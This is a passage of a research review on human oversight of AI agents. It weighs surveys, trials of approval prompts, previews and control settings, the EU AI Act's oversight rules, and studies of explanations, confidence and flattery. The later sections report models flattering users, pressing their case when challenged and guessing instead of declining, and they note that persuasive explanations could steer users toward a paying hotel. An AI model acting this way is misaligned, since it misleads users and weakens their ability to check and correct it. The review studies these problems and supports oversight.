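The surveys differ in their samples as well as their questions. More than half of Wheeler's participants used a language model at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI. Conjointly surveyed Australian adults in general, only 48.6% of whom had ever used generative AI, according to ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026). Age matters too. Among Conjointly's respondents over 55, 65% would not let an agent do any of the tasks unchecked, while three-quarters of Wheeler's sample were under 45.

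That partly explains why travel came top in one survey and close to bottom in the other. The choice of tasks also helps explain the difference, because only one of Wheeler's five travel scenarios involved booking anything. The others included packing lists and restaurant recommendations. EY (2026), another consultancy, also found that Australians and New Zealanders were most open to AI acting by itself on routine tasks they could reverse.

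The surveys with the best samples didn't ask what people would delegate to an agent. Pew Research Center recruits its panel at random, so people can't volunteer because they like the subject. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults about chatbots, smart devices and their views of AI's effects. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) describes Gallup's survey of 23,717 US employees, which measured how often people use AI at work. Neither survey's data on AI use shows how many people would let an agent act without asking them first.

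### A fall from 75% to 56% in a month

Employers must decide whether to let agents change live software, meaning the systems customers use, without human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents told the technology site VentureBeat that they allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share was 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

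The samples are only loosely comparable, because VentureBeat drew each from different volunteers among its own readers and panel members. Final decision-makers on buying AI rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were more permissive than average in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

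Plumb concludes that the surveyed organisations shifted meaningfully, but separate samples can't show that any organisation changed its mind. It would also be strange for so many to reverse a plan for the coming year in one month. The August figure rests on only about 118 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about nine points even if VentureBeat had picked them at random. Another wave of the same research, reported by Machine Learning Times, put the share at about two-thirds. With readings of 67%, 75% and 56%, it is hard to tell a trend from a change in who replied.

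These figures also don't measure trust, despite the headline. In August, 32% of organisations with agents already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for low-risk cases. In the survey wave where two-thirds allowed or planned to allow them, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted the automated tests that would replace the reviewer. Firms, like individuals, can rely on something they don't fully trust, which may be reasonable for a minor change.

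Other business surveys show how much the wording can change the result. Lichtenberg (2025, *HBR*) reports that only 6% of companies fully trust agents to handle core business processes. Pogorelec (2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. A company could easily have AI that can act on its own without fully trusting it to handle core processes.

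### Saying and doing

Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). Claude Code's records show experienced users turning increasingly to auto-approve. Both findings can be true, because they cover different people and because someone who uses auto-approve and interrupts once has still intervened. Still, there are good reasons to expect a gap between what people say and what they do.

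Surveys probably overstate how closely people will supervise agents. It is easy to answer "I would want to approve it first" about one imaginary purchase, but much harder to keep checking through the fortieth request of an afternoon.

These surveys may also overstate people's eagerness to delegate. Wheeler and Shao both asked people to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, which real agents often can't. Willingness to pay is another test of eagerness, and Wheeler's respondents offered a median of $10 for a one-off service, with 29% of answers at zero. The median was only $5 for travel, the area they most wanted to delegate. It was highest, at $15, for work tasks, which they were less keen than average to delegate. Even these offers were hypothetical, and one was for $200,000.

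People sometimes can't delegate the work they would like to. Shao and colleagues compared their results with usage records from the Claude chatbot and found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of its use. They interpret this as unmet demand, which it could be if employers forbid AI or the tools don't suit the work. But those occupations may also employ few people, and the records date from the winter of 2024–25, when the chatbot could carry out few tasks by itself.

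People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 43% of the most advanced AI users said they deliberately did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of others. They may well do this, but it is also the answer a conscientious professional would want to give.

General attitudes toward AI are also a poor guide to whether people use it. A June survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Over the same period, chatbots went from a novelty to a tool that 49% of adults use, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

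For human autonomy, people's behaviour isn't always a better guide to what they want than their answers. Someone who says they want to approve every purchase but clicks through the prompts unread may have learned that the prompts are pointless, in which case their behaviour is the better guide to what they would endorse. They may also just be tired, in which case their answer is. Asking the same people again after some months with an agent would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wheeler and Shao each surveyed people only once.

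## Trials of approval, preview and control settings

Many people tell surveys that they want to approve what an agent does, yet users who see approval prompts accept nearly all of them. Designers can change when an agent asks, what it shows the user and what it may do without asking. These settings can affect three outcomes:

- whether people feel in control
- whether they catch the agent's errors
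- whether they finish the task

Felt control is how much control people report having in a questionnaire, and effective control is their ability to change or stop what the agent does when they would want to. A person can have either one without the other. For example, a disconnected stop button makes users feel in control until they need to use it, and a spending cap still limits the agent after the user has forgotten about it.

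### Six ways to control an agent

A self-employed designer who uses an agent to manage email and payments has six main ways to control it. Each requires something different of the designer and has its own weaknesses.

Approval prompts require the designer to be available, understand each request and judge it. If most requests are harmless, the designer can develop approval fatigue. Prompts can also stop work: if the designer is on a plane, the agent waits and the invoice goes unpaid.

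A preview shows what the agent will do, such as the text of an email or the steps of a plan. The user has to read it and compare it with what they want, and can catch only faults that are visible in it. They may spot a rude sentence in a draft email but miss that the agent misread a client's previous message.

Limits by task are rules that the designer sets in advance. For instance, the agent may write only to existing contacts and pay no more than £100 at a time. These rules keep working when the designer is tired, but they require the designer to foresee what could go wrong. An agent could make ten payments of £90 without breaking the £100 rule. Detailed rules are also tiring to manage. In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for agents that browse the web, users felt safer with control over what the agent could see, but fine-grained control took more mental effort.

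When an agent is set to pause on risk, separate software checks each action and flags only those that look dangerous for the designer to decide on. The designer has few decisions to make, but gets no warning of dangers the software misses and may take the lack of warnings as a sign that all is well.

Interruption lets the designer stop or redirect the agent while it works. Dust's *Steering* describes a product that displays each step and lets the user send messages while the task is running. The designer has to be watching to intervene, and the agent can send an email before anyone has time to object. Stopping the agent halfway may also leave a task partly done, such as when it has paid a deposit but not placed the order.

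People may also stop using such controls, which then provide little oversight even if they work. *Steering While It Speaks* (2026) covers only its author's four weeks with a spoken morning briefing that had three controls for changing it as it played. Every command worked, but the author almost stopped using the controls after the first week. In two of the four weekly notes, the author asked for a display of what pressing a control would do.

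Undo lets the designer reverse an action afterwards, such as archiving a message. It takes no effort when the agent is right, but the designer must notice a mistake in time. It also can't reverse most effects outside the agent's own systems, such as a client having read an email.

### Approving every message or only the risky ones

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, compared an agent that always asks the user, one that never asks, and one that pauses only when there is a risk. They collected real personal information from 450 people, including three things each person wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about travel.

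The researchers randomly varied when the agent asked for approval and what information it could access. It asked before every message, only when a second model detected sensitive information, or never. It could access everything the person had provided, everything except the sensitive items, or nothing. This made nine groups of about 50 people each.

Among people whose agent had full access, those with the pausing agent reported 0.79 points less concern about privacy and 0.49 points more trust than those who approved every message. Among people who approved every message, keeping the sensitive items from the agent lowered concern by 1.39 points and raised trust by 0.88, so pausing had a little over half the effect of withholding the data. People whose agent never asked gave much the same ratings as those whose agent always asked.

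Pausing helped only when the agent had personal data. When it had none, concern was about one point higher with pausing than with approval of every message, according to the researchers' model. This is probably because the agent had almost nothing to pause for, so people mostly watched it send messages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pausing reduces the harm that giving an agent personal data does to people's attitudes. Pausing did narrow the gap between people whose agent had personal data and people whose agent had none, but partly by making the second group more worried.

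The researchers also report that, among people whose agents had full access, those with the pausing agent felt more in control than those who approved everything. Across all nine groups, the share of people who felt in control was highest (86%) among those who approved every message from an agent with nothing sensitive to reveal, and lowest (42%) among those whose agent had full access and never asked.

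Unlike most trials of these settings, this one also recorded whether people caught errors. For all 150 people whose agent had full access, the agent's messages actually leaked at least one item the person had marked as sensitive.

| Agent's setting | Noticed sensitive information | Noticed and removed at least one item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked about every message | 31 of 50 (62%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
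| Paused when it detected a leak | 34 of 50 (68%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Never asked | 29 of 50 (58%) | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pausing helped people identify leaks. But three more people identified leaks in the pausing group than in the group asked to approve everything, a difference that chance could easily produce, and slightly fewer people in the pausing group removed anything. The trial therefore provides good evidence that pausing improved felt control when an agent had secrets, but not that it improved effective control. Pausing may let people catch about as many leaks while answering fewer requests, which would be a benefit, but the groups were too small to rule out a large difference in leaks caught.

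In the pausing group, 16 of the 50 people said afterwards that the agent's messages had contained nothing sensitive, even though they had defined the sensitive items themselves minutes earlier and each had received at least one correct warning.

In 2,250 messages, the leak-detection software raised three false alarms and missed 61 leaks, about one in six of all leaks. People for whom it missed a leak trusted the agent less, which suggests that some of them noticed. The researchers replaced 11 participants for whom the software had missed leaks and never given a correct warning. That made sense for studying how people respond to a pause, but it removed the people for whom the setting had failed completely. The results therefore describe pausing when detection works at least some of the time.

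The trial had no measure of whether people finished a task, because the chat was largely scripted.

### Confirming a business trip

People might value being asked for confirmation even if they catch few errors. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing automation and control*, analysing answers from 462 employed adults in Germany. Participants asked a chatbot to file a business trip request. For one group, the chatbot filed the request as soon as it had enough information. For the other, it first listed the details and waited for confirmation.

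Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot, their autonomy in doing the task, and the chatbot's transparency, ease of use and usefulness. Asking for confirmation made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. A test that combined them found a barely significant difference (p = 0.047), but such a test can show that the pattern of ratings differed without showing which version people preferred. The abstract describes this as a significant overall impact, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

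The trip was also fictional. Participants played an employee called Anna Schneider, so a wrong date would not have affected them, and they had little reason to care whether the chatbot asked first. The designer in the earlier example might care much more when spending their own money.

Hennekeuser and colleagues measured only perceptions. They planted no mistakes in the trip details, so the trial can't show whether confirmation helps people catch mistakes. It also can't show whether confirmation helps people finish, because participants continued until the chatbot confirmed the request, and the analysis excluded anyone who gave up. More people abandoned the survey in the automatic group (135, compared with 107), but they could have had many reasons for leaving.

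### Hearing what the agent is doing

An agent can also keep people informed without asking them to decide anything. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people in a mock-up of a car. Participants gave a voice assistant multi-step requests, such as finding a contact's address in an email, planning the route and adding a charging stop. One version stayed silent until it had finished, while the other announced its steps and results every five seconds. Everyone used both versions, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

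The two versions finished at the same time, but the one with updates felt faster to people. They also trusted it more, had a better overall experience and reported slightly less mental load. If the differences between people's two ratings follow a normal distribution, the effect sizes imply that about 84% of people found the version with updates faster and about 65% trusted it more.

Updates made the assistant seem faster without making it faster, so they might also make an unreliable assistant seem trustworthy. Kirmayr and colleagues didn't vary the assistant's reliability or count the errors that people caught, so this trial, too, measured only perceptions. Updates could still improve effective control, because a driver who hears that the assistant has found an address in Ulm can object if their friend lives in Bonn.

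The experiment compared updates with silence but didn't test different amounts of detail, so the evidence on detail comes from interviews with the same participants. They wanted a lot of detail at first, less as the assistant proved reliable, and more again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. An assistant could follow this pattern only if it recognised which requests were unfamiliar or ambiguous. If it mistook one of these for a routine request, it would leave out detail the driver needed.

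Saying less has other drawbacks. In *When2Talk* (2026), passengers on automated rides found an in-car agent less disruptive when it took account of the situation before speaking. But where that agent stayed silent, passengers rated another version's spoken messages as more useful.

### More control over a research proposal

The trials so far varied how much an agent asked or reported. *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (2026) instead varied what people could change. In that study, 54 researchers used AI agents to develop a research proposal in their own field, with one of three levels of control chosen at random:

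- With low control, they chose and adjusted the initial idea, and the agents wrote and revised the rest.
- With medium control, they could also choose papers, ask for changes to a section and pick from suggested improvements, but they couldn't edit the text in the system.
- With intensive control, they could also edit the text, highlight a passage for the agents to rewrite and change the criteria for judging the proposal.

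Afterwards, participants rated how well the system had supported their creativity and how much effort the task had taken. The study excluded three people with extreme ratings, which left 17 at each level.

| Control | Creativity support (0–100) | Effort (0–100) | Requests for a full proposal, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 59.7 | 50.4 | 11.8 |
| Medium | 53.1 | 52.6 | 6.3 |
| Intensive | 63.2 | 51.6 | 5.6 |

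Support was lowest at the middle level of control, perhaps because people at that level could see what was wrong with a sentence but couldn't fix it themselves. However, the differences in support and effort weren't significant, so the dip may be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they would need 160 people to detect a medium-sized difference. The study therefore doesn't rule out that more control helps, or that a middle level is worst.

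The software's logs provide firmer evidence of how people adapted. Those with low control asked for a complete new proposal about twice as often as the others, because they had no other way to change a draft. Having fewer controls didn't spare them effort, since they made repeated attempts instead of edits.

Interviews with the participants suggest why extra controls may help less than expected. One participant highlighted a sentence to ask for more detail, and the agent replaced the whole paragraph, losing important information. Another had every available control, including tools for editing the proposal, but didn't know enough to tell whether the method the agent suggested, social network analysis, suited the research question.

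People with more control didn't always feel that the work was theirs, either. Of the 51 people, 27 called the proposal joint work, 16 called it the AI's and eight called it their own. Those who called it the AI's work gave the AI most of the credit at every level of control.

This trial measured perceptions and behaviour but not errors, and no independent evaluator judged the finished proposals. People at the three levels produced similar numbers of distinct proposals per hour, which is a rough measure of task completion. The trial couldn't test the effect of undo because everyone could restore earlier versions. One participant had to look back through those versions to work out what a request had changed, so undo can take some effort to use.

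A study by He and colleagues measured errors and results, and found that involving people in a booking agent's plans and actions barely improved people's judgment or the agent's overall accuracy. Together with Zhang and colleagues' leak counts, this is a reason not to treat people feeling more in control as evidence that they can oversee an agent better.

### Settings for email and payments

These trials can't tell the designer which setting to use for each action, but the rule for deciding when to check can help. In that rule, a check is worthwhile if (1−p)·d·L is greater than its cost. Whether an action can be reversed affects L, the loss from an error that gets through. Suppose an error would cost V if the designer recovered nothing. If r is the share they can expect to recover and k is the cost of the trouble involved, then

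L = (1−r)·V + k

In an invented example, the designer could lose £500 if the agent archived an important email, and £500 if it paid the wrong person. They would usually find the email in time, so r might be 0.95 and k £1, which makes L £26. A bank transfer is harder to recover, so r might be 0.2 and k £20, which makes L £420. If the agent is right 97% of the time and a 50p check catches half of its errors, checking saves an average of 39p on the email and £6.30 on the payment, before the cost of the check. Only the payment is worth checking, even though the same amount was at stake. The designer can use the same reasoning for the agent's other actions.

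| Action | Reversible? | Possible loss | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort and archive mail | Yes, if noticed | Usually small | Act alone, with a log and undo |
| Draft a reply | Yes, nothing has been sent | Almost none | Act alone |
| Confirm a meeting with a known client | Partly, by sending a correction | Small | Wait ten minutes before sending, so the designer can cancel |
| Send a price quotation | Rarely | Hundreds of pounds | Preview the text, price and recipient |
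| Pay a regular bill | With difficulty | Under £100 | Act alone within limits per payment and per month; pause if the amount or account changes |
| Pay a new account | Often not | Thousands of pounds | Ask for approval, after an independent check |
| Delete mail permanently | No | Hard to predict | Block |

If the agent takes 200 actions in a week, including two quotations and one payment to a new account, the designer has to judge three requests instead of 200. That should make it easier to read each one properly.

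A payment to a new account needs more than an approval prompt. A fraudster can send an invoice that looks like a supplier's but contains a different account number. If the agent copies that number into its preview, the designer will see that the preview matches the invoice and approve the payment. In the rule, d is then close to zero however carefully the designer reads. To raise d, the designer needs evidence from a source other than the invoice, such as a call to the supplier on a number from an old contract.

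Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026), which offers professional advice rather than experimental evidence, recommends a similar exercise for companies. Designers and engineers list the points where an agent makes a decision, then use a matrix of impact and risk to choose which ones to show the user. Some decisions need a preview, while others need only a log entry.

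Besides reversibility and loss, the rule includes v, the value of taking part, and only the designer can say how large it is. For example, the designer may feel that they ought to personally write a condolence note to a client, even though little money is at risk and the agent might write a good one.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

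- understand what it can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely

Article 14 therefore requires some form of interruption, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

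A system can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Act exempts some systems in these areas that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Article 14 would normally not cover the designer's email agent, but it probably would if a company used the same agent to rank emailed job applications.

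These oversight rules don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The Parliament and the Council postponed the rules through an amending regulation in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement was 16 months for Annex III systems and didn't change the oversight obligations.

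Article 14 is about effective control, so a developer couldn't prove compliance just by reporting that users feel in charge. But the article doesn't set how many errors an overseer must catch. A system could have a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and its overseers could still miss a leak after being correctly warned of it. About a third of the people using Zhang and colleagues' pausing agent apparently did. Official standards could specify a test, and a developer that follows them would be presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament, and it covered quality management.

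## Trials of explanations, stated confidence and human-like manner

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to interpret its output correctly, and explanations from the system might help them do so. Designers also choose how sure an agent sounds and how agreeable it is. All these choices can change what people believe about the agent's work without changing what it is allowed to do. Extra trust helps only if the agent deserves it, so a useful trial has to measure the quality of people's decisions as well as their trust.

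### Screening applications with and without reasons

MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, rejects about half of its applications in a first screening. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested whether AI could help with this step. They had 228 people screen 48 applications to a 2024 challenge on health equity, with two and a half minutes per application. Seventy-two were Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

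The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions. In one, people had no AI recommendation. In another, they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the application on each criterion. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's written reasons. Everyone could open an AI-written summary of the application, so even the condition without a recommendation involved some AI.

Solve's screeners treat three of its five criteria as factual: whether a prototype exists, whether the project addresses the challenge, and whether it uses technology. They treat the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The table gives the share of applications that people passed.

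| GPT-4's verdict | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Screeners who couldn't see GPT-4's verdict agreed with it 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with only a recommendation and 75% with reasons as well, so the reasons added very little overall. They made a clear difference only for the 17 applications that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds, where they cut the pass rate by another 11.5 percentage points. For these applications, screeners had no facts to check GPT-4's reasons against.

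GPT-4 produced both its verdict and its reasons by generating likely text, as Lane and colleagues point out, so the reasons also weren't a record of how it reached the verdict. In Lee and See's terms, knowing how a system works is a basis for trusting its process. A screener who reads the reasons may feel they now know this, when they have mainly learned that GPT-4 can write a plausible case.

### More agreement without better choices

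To see whether people chose well, the researchers had separate judges rate the 48 applications. If people screened well, the applications they passed should have higher ratings than the ones they failed. The regression results imply the following gaps, in rating points, between passed and failed applications.

| Judges' rating | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
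| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of help widened the gap on all four ratings. The 2025 paper concludes that bare recommendations beat explained ones, but these figures barely separate the two, which differ by at most 0.07 points with a standard error of about 0.05 on each estimate. Explained recommendations also did slightly better on feasibility. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), concludes more cautiously that both kinds of help beat unaided screening, and that adding explanations increased compliance but did not further improve quality.

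The results of a 2026 version were less favorable to explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Adding reasons substantially increased false negatives, meaning applications that people rejected although an expert panel would have advanced them. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, says that the panel had four members and that reasons also reduced the opposite error of passing weak applications.

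The conclusions may differ because the benchmark changed, and a panel's pass-or-fail verdicts needn't match judges' average ratings. All three versions report that adding reasons to a recommendation made people comply more but did not improve their decisions. It is less certain whether the reasons cancel the benefit of the recommendation.

False negatives also depend on how strict the adviser is. Solve wanted to reject more than half of its applications, so the researchers counted a criterion as passed only if GPT-4 scored it at least 75%. GPT-4 then passed 42% of the applications, compared with 68% for unaided screeners. Screeners who follow a strict adviser more closely will usually reject more good applications, while following a lenient one more closely might let more bad ones through.

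Wright quotes the 2026 paper as finding that persuasive text replaced independent checking. The first 2025 paper gives this only limited support. People spent about the same time on each decision in every condition, though the countdown left little room for a difference. People who clicked around an application more were more likely to overrule an explained rejection on factual grounds. But people chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with a rejection may have clicked more to look for evidence against it.

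Both Wright and Okoone describe the 228 screeners as experienced, but fewer than a third were. This matters less because experts and non-experts mostly responded alike. The exception was an explained recommendation to pass, which swayed the non-experts but had no clear effect on the experts.

### Explanations that people like

Eye tracking provides more direct evidence that people read an explanation instead of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that advised people who plan nurses' shifts. When the advice came with explanations, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They said they valued the explanations, and four of them linked the explanations to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. Yet explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted,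 how confident they were, or how they scored the system on a trust questionnaire.

The researchers suspect that their explanations weren't prominent or concise enough to affect decisions. A lack of prominence seems an unlikely cause, given where people were looking. The explanations may have contained nothing that would change experienced schedulers' minds.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by narrative explanations of varying persuasiveness. The narratives made people rely on the predictions somewhat more, but accuracy stayed about the same at every level of persuasiveness. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives could make decisions worse.

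Where there is no right answer, an explanation can still move people towards the option its designer prefers. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), short model-written explanations for recommended options led to more sustainable choices when they framed sustainability as a benefit or mentioned what other people choose. Explanations that did neither left choices at chance. The difference in length between the two options' explanations didn't predict which option people chose (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.84).

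A booking agent could use the same techniques to sell the hotel that pays the most commission, and about thirty words might be enough.

People also don't always want explanations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Alex Chan's *Preference for Explanations* studied loan allocation decisions and found that people were happy to use an AI's predictions but much less eager to see explanations that might reveal something uncomfortable about bias or their own choices. Users may therefore skip an optional explanation when it matters most.

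### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A user deciding whether to check an answer mainly needs to know how likely it is to be right. The model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer, can differ from the confidence its wording conveys, and both can differ from how confident the user is that the answer is right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, study two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, reports that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

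Correcting a user's overconfidence in an agent doesn't help them tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. In an invented example, an agent answers 100 questions about train times. Its internal confidence is 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half, and both figures are accurate, so 70 answers are right. It states all 100 in the same flat tone. A user who gives each answer an 85% chance of being right is overconfident by 15 points. If they learn to lower their estimate to 70%, it matches the agent's overall accuracy, but they still can't tell the 90% answers from the 50% ones.

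Suppose a wrong answer costs £20, a check costs £2, and a check catches half of the errors. Under the rule for deciding when to check, the user who believes every answer is 70% likely to be right should check them all, because each check saves £3 on average. Over 100 answers, the net benefit is £100. If the agent had marked the doubtful half, the user would check only those 50 answers, saving £5 per check on average, for a net benefit of £150.

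Steyvers thinks developers can adjust explanations so that users can better judge the model's uncertainty. That would help only as far as the model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy. A percentage in an agent's answer isn't necessarily its internal confidence. GPT-4 wrote a percentage for each of Solve's criteria, but Lane and colleagues caution that these were learned ways of expressing certainty rather than true probabilities. In the quiz tournaments, an agent's stated confidence gave teams little help when they disagreed with the agent.

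### Guessing or declining to answer

An AI can also express doubt by declining to answer. This matters because people rarely say "I don't know" once an AI has given them an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues found that wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. They also found that people sought and followed the advice less when accuracy was rewarded.

Products differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, reports accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

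The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put that rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate needs converting before a user can do much with it. If A is a model's accuracy and g is its guessing rate, the share of its given answers that are right is

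A / (A + (1 − A)·g)

Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, the first model answers 59% wrongly and the second 4%, and both decline the rest. Then 63% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 96% of the second's. A user could accept the second model's answers with little checking, although it would decline 48 of every 100 questions.

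A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would have a perfect rate but be useless. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

In an October update, the firm also removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' overall scores, so results from different versions of the test aren't directly comparable. Recalling facts is only part of an agent's work. An agent can look up a train time it doesn't know, and its guessing rate gives little indication of whether it will stop halfway through a booking that has started to go wrong.

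### Flattery and personality

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common it was in 11 models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing only posts where the community had voted that the writer was. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

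The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people read a conflict from the forum and imagined themselves as the writer. They saw an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds. The first two rows give differences on a scale from 1 to 7.

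| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, they placed more trust in the response that contradicted the majority verdict on Reddit, which suggests badly calibrated trust to the extent that the vote correctly identified who was wrong. There was no verdict on the conflicts in the second experiment, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

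The first experiment had no neutral comparison, because the other response sided with the community against the writer. Some of the two-point difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their own behaviour, rather than flattery raising it. A response that laid out the dispute without taking sides would have separated the two effects.

The word "dependence" in the title also overstates what the study measured. People said after a single session that they would come back, but the researchers didn't follow up to see whether they did, and didn't record whether anyone apologised.

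Human-like style and flattery are easy to confuse because warm assistants often show both. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote the AI's responses in either a human-like or a machine-like style, and the effects of sycophancy appeared with both styles. Making an agent sound like a machine would therefore be a poor defence against flattery. What the agent talks about may matter more than its style. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so users had less to weigh against their own account.

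An agent's personality can affect the work itself as well as how people feel about the agent. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people make advertisements for a think tank with AI agents instructed to show different levels of traits such as agreeableness. The teams produced 7,266 ads, which 1,995 people rated. The researchers also ran ads on the social network X, generating nearly five million impressions. The personalities of both the person and the agent affected teamwork and the quality of the ads, so designers can't assume that one manner will suit everyone.

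Flattery can also make it harder to correct an agent. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged a generative model's output when they believed it was wrong. The more they pushed back, the more the model tried to persuade them, partly through flattery. A user who asks an agent "are you sure?" only hears from the same source again, though they may feel they have checked its work. The designer who compares a payment preview with a fraudulent invoice has the same problem.

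### Protecting people's own judgment

Designers could have people answer before seeing the AI's view, so that they have an opinion to defend. Several of Solve's screeners suggested this in interviews, but Lane and colleagues haven't tested it. The quiz teams in the earlier tournaments committed to an answer first and improved greatly once they saw the agents' answers. But because all the teams committed first, the tournaments can't show whether doing so helped.

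Lane and colleagues expect this to take more time and mental effort. If recording a first verdict took 30 seconds, and two screeners read each of the 531 applications to the health challenge, Solve would need about nine more hours of work. That seems reasonable for a funding decision, but spending 30 seconds before each of an agent's 200 weekly actions would take its user 100 minutes a week.

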